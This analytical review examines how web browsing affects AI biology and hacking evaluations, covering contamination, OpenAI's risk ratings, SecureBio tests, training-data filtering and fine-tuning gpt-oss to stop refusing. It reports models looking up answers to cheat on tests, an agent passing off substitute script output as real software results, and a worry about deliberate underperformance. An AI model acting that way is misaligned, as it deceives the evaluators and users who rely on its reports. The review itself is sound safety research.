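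Preventing contamination has drawbacks too. OpenAI said it would block sites that contain answers and write new tests to keep off the internet. For o3 and o4-mini, it published only the hacking-contest scores without browsing, because a browser would let the models look up answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, used a language model to search its records of past tests and found that GPT-5 and o3 had taken solutions to old contests from the web. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It allows the hacking agents this limited access because they also used the internet legitimately, for example to read software documentation.

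These controls are still needed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models in 2026 still took unintended shortcuts in hacking tests, including searching for the answers.

### When looking up an answer is a capability

A copied answer spoils a test meant to measure reasoning, but someone who wants to do harm has no reason to care whether a model worked out a method or found it on a web page. When the real task has a published solution, finding the right page, recognising that it applies and adapting the solution all help that person.

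CAISI allows for this by defining solution contamination as information that the evaluator did not intend the agent to have and that would not be available in the realistic setting. A programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the future repair, so an agent that finds the repair online has cheated. But when an attacker exploits a known software flaw, the instructions may already be public. CAISI runs CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit such flaws, and forbids the agent to look up detailed analyses or exploit code. The rule makes sense for testing whether a model can write an exploit from a short description, but a real attacker would not follow it.

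It also matters what the model takes from the page. A contest flag is a string of characters that is worthless outside the contest, like the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice test, but a write-up that explains a technique can be useful elsewhere. In most of the cases that Lee and colleagues counted, the agent copied the flag, which shows little more than skill at finding answer keys. In the other 8 cases, it found a write-up and used it to solve the challenge, which is closer to what a misuser would want. Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants normally begin by searching for similar cases.

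OpenAI's Cyber Range test provides some evidence of how much a written solution can help. OpenAI placed models in two simulated computer networks and gave each a goal. No model, including o3 and o4-mini with browsing, reached the goal unaided or with a rough plan. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution code, both o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded. The code was written for those networks, so it was more specific than most of what an attacker could find online. The models could use a solution that they could neither write nor find. If a solution for a real target has been published, a model with browsing might find it.

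The risk therefore depends on how often a published solution exists. If s is the share of real tasks that have one, then

P(success) = s × P(success when a solution is published) + (1 − s) × P(success when none is)

Suppose a browsing model succeeds at 90% of tasks with a published solution and 40% of tasks without one. Nearly all old contest challenges have write-ups, so an ordinary test would give a score close to 90%. Removing the contaminated runs would bring the score close to 40%. If half of an attacker's possible targets had published solutions, the model's success rate across all the targets would be 65%, which neither score would show.

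The value of s also depends on the attacker. The filtered scores understate what browsing adds for someone willing to break into any poorly maintained system, who can choose one with a known flaw. Someone who needs to enter one particular, well-maintained network may find no published solution, in which case the unfiltered scores overstate the model's help. Both sets of scores may overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI notes that contestants get one clear task, know that a vulnerability exists and usually have a hint, while real attackers must carry out long sequences of steps and avoid defenders.

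In biology, the tests with unpublished answers probably understate the value of search for planning, because they concentrate on practical problems that people seldom write about and leave out much of what a browser is best at finding. They are better tests of whether a model can replace experience. WMDP also understates the value of search, because a model that already knows most of the answers gains little from looking them up, even if search might help more on harder questions. But WMDP's answers are published, so some of the 3-point gain may come from pages about the test itself.

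None of these scores measures uplift, since a user might have found the same published solution with an ordinary search engine.

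## ChatGPT agent and its successors: when a browsing model was treated as high risk

Five months after deep research, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could act on the web as well as read it. The agent combined deep research's searching with a terminal for running code and a visual browser in which it could click and type. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), OpenAI treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk, one level above deep research.

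### Why OpenAI chose the High rating

The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model is rated High in this field if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and that it chose the High rating and the extra safeguards that come with it as a precaution.

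OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. The reasoning was that several recent improvements could together push a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could miss this. The argument doesn't establish where the threshold is. It depends on how close the earlier models really were, and tests of a model alone can't establish that, since the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model.

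The High threshold also covers only one of the two main routes to biological harm that OpenAI identified with outside specialists. It describes a model that helps novices obtain and use a known threat. The other route is a model that helps experts, and OpenAI took measures against that before launch too. OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to use the model persistently for weeks or months.

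### Questions that need a literature search

SecureBio, which had supplied virology questions for the deep research tests, provided the most direct evidence that searching made the agent more capable. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version through ChatGPT and found it better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot from retrieving and analysing many sources, and about as good on tasks that gain little. They judged that this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

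SecureBio tested whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not. It used control questions, which o3 always answered correctly, and hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's test of practical laboratory problems, the agent did no better than o3. It answered all 10 control questions correctly and failed all 15 hard ones.

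The result was different on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, where the answer might be in one publication or spread across several. The agent answered 4 of the ten correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

Ten questions are very few. If the agent had only had o3's average chance of 15% on each question, the probability of four or more correct answers would be

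P(4 or more out of 10) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(10 − k), summed over k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.05

A result this good would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The size of the improvement is even less certain, because 4 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The way SecureBio chose the questions also favoured the agent. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 50 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second gets about 25 right, even though the two are equally good. SecureBio's selection was less extreme, since o3 sometimes answered the hard questions correctly, but it skewed the comparison in the same direction.

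The virology result weakens this objection. SecureBio chose the hard virology questions by the same rule, so selection should have favoured the agent there too, but the agent still failed them. Its advantage appeared only on questions about the literature, as one would expect if searching helped. The baseline is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't say whether o3 could search during its ten runs. If o3 couldn't search, the gap may mostly reflect having a browser at all; otherwise it reflects how much better the new agent used one.

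While SecureBio was running two further tests, the agent apparently switched from long chains of searching, reasoning and coding to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3. Several things had changed at once, so the loss of searching may not explain the whole drop.

Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours asking the agent open-ended questions. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. They could also ask for background, experimental design and practical help in one request. In another exercise, the agent could not get some design software to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

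### Browsing and the other test scores

OpenAI also confirmed that o3's earlier 59% on PersonQA, the set of factual questions about people, came from the model without browsing. With browsing, o3 scored 97%. But browsing did not help models reproduce published AI research, even though the original code was online, perhaps because a model that finds the code still has a lot of work to do.

The biology scores are closer to this second case. On SecureBio's 350 virology questions, the helpful-only agent did no better with browsing than earlier models. On the unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, OpenAI saw "some uplift from browsing" but doesn't give the size in its text. Every model it tested beat the 80th-percentile expert on that set (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%).

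The agent and o3, both with browsing, also scored above 20% on each of the five stages in the long-form questions about making a biological threat. OpenAI took this as a sign that browsing models can bring together information on all five stages. But the research version of deep research had scored above 20% in every category without a browser, so the result isn't evidence that browsing was responsible.

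On ProtocolQA, the test about errors in published protocols, OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert's 42%. After more contaminated answers were removed, o3 scored below that median. The agent scored highest of the models in the new comparison but also fell short of 42%. Each of the test's 108 questions is worth almost a percentage point, so a few leaked answers were enough to determine whether o3 seemed to outperform a typical scientist.

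### What the experts thought of the agent

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It answered questions almost as well as a specialist, but it was weaker on tasks that required tools, where it sometimes gave incomplete responses or ran into technical faults.

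The experts thought the agent could cut days of research to minutes by pulling together knowledge about methods, protocols and equipment. They also found that it got details wrong, and that these errors could set back someone with moderate experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. If the agent saved three days on each of 20 research questions, a single uncaught error that caused a 90-day delay would more than cancel the 60 days saved. People who use only a search engine also make mistakes, so the net effect depends on how many errors the agent adds or prevents, which the sessions did not measure.

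The experts expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. This supports concern about people above the novice level better than it supports the High threshold, although the experts did warn about resourceful, persistent novices. Their view of novices was also a prediction, and a beginner often can't recognise a wrong answer and move on as an expert using the agent can.

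Specialists from another organisation, Signature Science, examined whether the agent could help someone design a new biological threat. They found that it combined published work effectively but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for producing designs that were new, feasible and dangerous. Outside experts had reached a similar view of deep research.

### The models of 2026

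OpenAI has since treated a series of models as High, including the reasoning version of GPT-5 ("similarly to ChatGPT agent") and, later, all three models in the GPT-5.6 family. The newer evaluations include much less information about search. For most of the biology scores below, neither OpenAI nor SecureBio states whether the model had a browser, and none comes with a score for the same model without one.

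OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, which OpenAI began offering in June to approved organisations only. OpenAI says the model met the threshold for High. It scored 53.3% on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that are not available online, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5. On ProtocolQA, whose protocols are widely published, it scored 36.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%. Since the main difference between the models was training, the gain on unpublished procedures probably came from stored knowledge and better reasoning about it.

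OpenAI mentions a browser for only one of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's six biology tests, a protein-design task. The model solved 3.1% of the problems, far below OpenAI's 50% threshold for concern. A successor followed in October and is the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests and every earlier model on three of them. It scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio's scientists concluded that it gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, but that a person still had to make up for its weak judgement and lack of perspective. The High threshold, however, concerns novices. SecureBio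 doesn't say whether the model could browse.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set out the case for a High rating in more detail. OpenAI now describes the threshold as meaningful assistance to novices in creating known severe threats. It believes a main obstacle for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and it uses four tests of those skills. The baseline is the 80th-percentile expert for three of the tests and the most common expert answer to each question for the tacit knowledge set.

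| Test | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right | Expert score used as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. That set has 60 questions, so the figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as successes for a cautious upper bound, which gives 54 out of 60. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. This is still above the threshold, but it assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

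Astra stayed below the threshold on only one of the four tests, ProtocolQA, whose source material is the easiest to find online. Astra's score is close to the 43% that OpenAI first reported for o3 in 2025, before it removed more contaminated answers. Either Astra had no browser in this test or, as with deep research, a browser was not enough to reach the threshold.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a slightly better one. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still calls the rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies with people may change it.

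The next level, Critical, is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. Astra fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. One of them is the only biology test in the card for which OpenAI mentions web search. Astra scored 0.528 on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600.

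In cybersecurity, by contrast, evaluators often turn the internet off. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, and part of its evidence came from tests without internet access. In one, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model without internet access can still use what it has memorised. In another test, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw from its training and succeeded with that one. OpenAI treats this as possible contamination.

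SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in OpenAI's most recent flagship, which suggests a plateau in biology. The model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The expert baseline is 21.6%. On an agentic test of misuse, the helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.6%, 72.8% and 69.8%, respectively.

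On World-Class Biology, where searching had seemed to help ChatGPT agent, the score instead fell from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. SecureBio does not say whether the models could browse for these tests, so a change in search access is one possible cause. Another is that the scores leave out refused questions, so two models may have answered different parts of the test.

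OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, notes that results fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and showed a small net improvement on the Critical-level ones. He is wary of reading much into this, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. He doubts, without much confidence, that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology.

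Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes the stronger claim that the company's Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. This judgement is about the model as a whole and doesn't separate what it knows from what it can look up.

An exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra more directly tested the idea that models are dangerous because they combine scattered information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of the exercise, in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas, and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring about users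 who don't know where to start, but less informative about someone who already has a known threat in mind and needs help finding and understanding the literature on it, which is the case the High threshold was written for.

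## Deep Ignorance: models trained without hazardous biology, then given the text

OpenAI's tests could not fully separate what a model knew from what it looked up, because every model had already learned a great deal of biology in training. To separate the two in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. They then asked the models the same questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. If a filtered model fails without the passage and succeeds with it, the knowledge must have come from the passage.

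The lead researchers came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open-weight models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, whereas it is harder to bring out knowledge the model never acquired.

### Removing the documents

The filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract these terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP test had linked to hazardous subjects, and then check that each term was relevant. If a document contained at least two of the terms, it went to the second stage, where a small language model trained as a classifier estimated the probability that the document was about a hazardous subject. In the study's example, the first stage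 flags advice to cover a cough because the advice mentions pathogens, but the classifier lets it through.

The classifier rejected a document if the estimated probability that it was hazardous was just over 1% or higher. It therefore removed a lot of harmless text, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. The word list was no more precise. On labelled samples, it caught about 98% of its target documents, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless.

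Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first phase of training used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong version used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak version did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

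All the models had the same design and settings and trained on the same number of tokens, so any large difference in their scores should come from the choice of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### What the filtered models knew

To measure stored knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that OpenAI also gave to deep research. Random guessing gets 25%, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the questions.

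O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In the second, the model never sees the four options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice.

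| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown together | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answers were scored separately, but 9 or 10 points better than chance when the options were shown together. In the second format, the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may have come from real knowledge or from clues in the options.

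O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the filtered model's lower score was not due to unfamiliarity with the format. The researchers also trained filtered models on scientific papers that Claude had rewritten to contain false biology. This often raised the models' scores, even though false papers should not teach true facts. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Small differences on these tests are therefore weak evidence about knowledge.

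Filtering left general ability almost unchanged. Scores on MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, fell by less than two points with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher overall average, mostly because of a test of predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

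### The same questions with the passage

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers related to hazardous biology. The closed-book version gave the model being tested only the question and the options. The open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues published the results as a bar chart without exact scores. In their summary, the filtered models did little better than chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. Filtering removed much of the models' stored knowledge but barely affected their ability to use the same knowledge when it was supplied as text. The small gap on the open-book version was perhaps because prior knowledge of a subject helps a reader get more out of a text. A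 second safeguard made models worse at using the supplied text, but no defence the researchers tested withstood combined attacks.

The test measured reading and left out searching. A browsing model has to find the right page before it can use it:

P(success by searching) = P(finds the right passage) × P(uses it correctly once found)

The open-book test estimates only the last term. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to retrieval that always works, with no irrelevant, misleading or conflicting pages. A filtered model might do much worse with a real browser, because a model that has never seen a field's vocabulary may not know what to type or which of ten results to open. The open-book scores are therefore probably close to the best that filtered models of this size could achieve with a browser.

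Larger models could do better. The models in the study were small even for 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72% on that set. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions or use tools, so they could not have worked as browsing agents. Choosing one of four answers after being given the abstract is also much easier than turning several long papers into a workable plan.

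### O'Brien's change of view

O'Brien and colleagues suggested in their 2025 footnote about search tools that anyone who could give a model the right passage could do just as well without the model. If so, the open-book result matters less, because the main weakness they had found in filtering is not very useful to an attacker.

The open-book test can't show whether the footnote was right. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but they asked Claude for challenging questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. They give no human scores, so the models may or may not have understood something that a novice would have missed.

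When the study came out, co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The 2026 conference version of the paper no longer has the footnote, and in autumn 2026 O'Brien publicly withdrew its argument. He wrote that the models of summer 2025 had offered no obvious uplift to attackers who already had search tools or the relevant data, and that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of that time. He offered his own work as a counterexample, since he knows how to program but still benefits enormously from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night.

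O'Brien's example shows the flaw in the footnote's reasoning. People who have all the information they need, and the skill to use it, can still get much more done with a model that does the work for them. The example is less informative about biology, because an agent can run and test code by itself, while a laboratory experiment needs someone to carry it out. O'Brien is also an expert saving time, unlike a novice who lacks the skill to do the work at all. The footnote could still be roughly right about some of the physical steps.

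He also thinks the paper made filtering look too good and should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can train them on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. He worries that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. He wants a way to stop an open-weight model from learning hazardous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, which he believes will take new science. He believes aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve.

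### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

Even without a browser or further training, a filtered model still has the general science behind the missing documents. Critics of filtering argue that a sufficiently capable model could use that science to reconstruct the missing knowledge, as the people who first discovered it did. Legitimate scientific work requires the same reasoning, so a developer could not remove that ability without making the model less useful for such work.

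How much a model can work out for itself depends on the kind of knowledge. In the synthesiser repair, a model that understood electronics could work out that a part in one voice's circuit was failing as it warmed up, but no amount of reasoning would give it the serial number at which the factory had switched circuit boards, because that depended on what one company happened to do. Much of experimental biology is more like the serial number, since someone had to run an experiment and record the result.

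Filtering has worked better for hazardous biology than for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Writing something abusive takes no precise knowledge, and other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate. By the same reasoning, filtering would not make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request.

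*Deep Ignorance* can't show how well a strong model could reconstruct the missing facts, because its models were too weak at reasoning. Some evidence comes from protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements.

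For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. For the filtered models it rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. The larger filtered models were somewhat better at predicting viral proteins despite having trained on none, probably because they had learned from similar proteins in other organisms. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Maiwald and colleagues cite Rathi and Radford, who found the same trend in text models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. So far, filtering has had a larger effect on bigger models, but all of these models are far smaller than those most likely to work out a missing fact by reasoning.

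*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), is less encouraging. It concerns Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Researchers found signals in the model's internal activity that predicted properties of the excluded viruses about as well as signals from unfiltered models did. Such signals show that a model contains the information, but they don't show that an ordinary user could get it out.

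### What filtering still achieves

Supporters of filtering reply that it still removes one route to the knowledge. Suppose a model can get a hazardous fact from memory with probability m, by searching with probability s, and by working it out with probability d. If the three are independent, then

P(model can supply the fact) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s)(1 − d)

If m = 80%, s = 70% and d = 10%, and filtering reduces m to zero, the model's chance of supplying the fact without a browser falls from 82% to 10%. With a browser, it falls only from 95% to 73%, so search access removes most of the benefit of filtering in this example. Filtering could help more than this, because a model that knows less may also search less well, and because s is close to zero for facts that are not online.

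Some critics think filtering the training data is unnecessary for models that can browse the web. A developer already needs some way to stop such a model from using dangerous pages, such as training it to refuse or monitoring its answers, and the same methods would stop it from repeating dangerous facts from memory. This argument has some force for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can watch every request. But monitoring sometimes fails, and a filtered model can reveal less when it does. A company that filters could still give trusted users the missing material in a separate database.

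The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because users can switch off any monitoring and train away refusals. Filtering is harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to hazardous biology, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed after a few hundred steps of such training.

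But Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such 10,000-step run at about $50, and estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. That estimate goes a little beyond the original result, since the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run. In their own experiments with protein models, though, Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance almost completely, for at most about $80 of computing.

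Both estimates assume that the person already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, and note that creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000. Putting a passage in the prompt doesn't require a large collection or any training, so it is the easier way around the filter for a model with a browser. OpenAI got less encouraging results than *Deep Ignorance* when it tried filtering with its own open-weight models, gpt-oss.

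## gpt-oss: an open-weight model trained to use a browser on hazardous biology

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. How often the released version refuses requests is weak evidence of how dangerous a modified version could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger model they could. They all worked at OpenAI, and their results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

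### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised training data, and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss further. The novice in OpenAI's High threshold is much less capable. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of the data they used, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what novices could get. But if a skilled group did the training and published the resulting model, a novice could download it. People had already published versions of other open-weight models with the refusals removed.

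The extra training, which the study calls malicious fine-tuning, was meant to stop the model refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, with little effect on general ability. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it better at alternating between reasoning, searching and reading while it worked on biology questions. OpenAI also gave the model extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts there.

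Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI chose browsing because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. "Substantially" is a generous description of the deep research results, where the biology gains OpenAI quantified were four points or less.

### Results by test

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold.

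| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Lower | Significantly above all three |

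How the model compares with human experts depends on the test. On the long-form questions, the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%, while the released model scored zero because it refused. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model scored below the 54% of an 80th-percentile expert, despite extra practice on protocols. OpenAI had blocked some websites during this test, including a large collection of protocols, to stop the model looking up the corrections. The result therefore shows a weakness in diagnosing errors, and someone whose problem has a published solution might do better with the same model.

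TroubleshootingBench needs no such blocking, because its protocols are not online. Biologists with doctorates wrote them out from their own laboratory work, then described what happens when a step goes wrong. OpenAI kept 52 of the protocols. TroubleshootingBench was the only one of the four tests on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead of its open-weight rivals. The original model was also ahead of them, so the malicious training doesn't explain the lead.

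Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The long-form questions were the only ones the original model often refused, so the browser probably produced much of the gain on the others. This is better evidence for the value of search than most of the deep research scores, though it still doesn't measure uplift.

Browsing barely helped gpt-oss with hacking. OpenAI trained a second version of the model on hacking contests, blocking pages with solutions in advance instead of discarding contaminated runs afterwards. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools or giving up too early, which more reading would not have fixed.

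### Rivals without the extra training

SecureBio ran four more biology tests: the VCT on virology, World-Class Biology, and one test each on work with certain high-risk pathogens and routine molecular biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average across the four. It did better than DeepSeek R1 with and without browsing, and its lead over R1 with browsing was about 3 to 5 points. A lead of that size is three to five questions on the virology test, which had 101 questions in the version used here. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio to include.

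The comparison favours gpt-oss because OpenAI didn't give the other models the malicious fine-tuning. Suppose R1 with a browser scores 40%, gpt-oss starts at 36%, and the training would add 8 points to either. Training only gpt-oss would put it 4 points ahead, at 44%, but training both would put R1 4 points ahead, at 48%. A lead of 3 to 5 points therefore doesn't show that gpt-oss would be the better starting point for an attacker with a million dollars to spend.

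This bias was on the cautious side for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, and leaving the rivals untrained makes that addition look larger. When Wallace and colleagues compared the released gpt-oss with its rivals, all without browsing, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the tests. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was available.

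The same bias makes the existing open-weight models look safer than they were, because OpenAI did not measure what R1 or Kimi K2 could do after the same training. Small additions can also accumulate, as OpenAI had argued when it rated ChatGPT agent High. If each of five releases is 4 points better than the best model before it, the fifth is 20 points better than the best model before the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

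### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also changed gpt-oss's training data. It reused GPT-4o's filter to remove hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and it cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight. To see what the halving did, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. The two models were about equally good on general tests of science and mathematics, so if the halving had weakened gpt-oss, o4-mini should have scored higher on biology. After OpenAI had trained both not to refuse, their biology scores were similar.

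This looks like a contradiction of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering brought small models close to chance on hazardous biology. But halving a dataset is very different from removing everything on a subject. Suppose a fact appears in n documents, and the model can learn it from any one of them. If a developer drops half of the documents at random, the chance that the fact disappears completely is

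P(all n documents removed) = 0.5^n

If a fact appears in ten documents, dropping half of all documents at random has about a 0.1% chance of removing all ten. A filter that independently catches each document with 98% probability would remove all ten about 82% of the time. If OpenAI halved the data by repeating the same documents less often, no fact would have disappeared. Models usually need to see a fact more than once to learn it well, so halving could still have some effect, but a large model may have enough examples left.

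*Deep Ignorance* also isolates the cause better, because it trained otherwise identical models on different text, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. If something else about gpt-oss made it better at biology, that could have hidden a loss from the halving. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous material, which OpenAI did not test separately.

Wallace and colleagues see a possible safety advantage in the result. If removing biology text from the training data weakens a model only a little, an attacker may also gain little by training it on more biology text. However, they did not try adding back the documents that the hazardous-material filter had removed, and they list this as one reason they might have underestimated the worst case.

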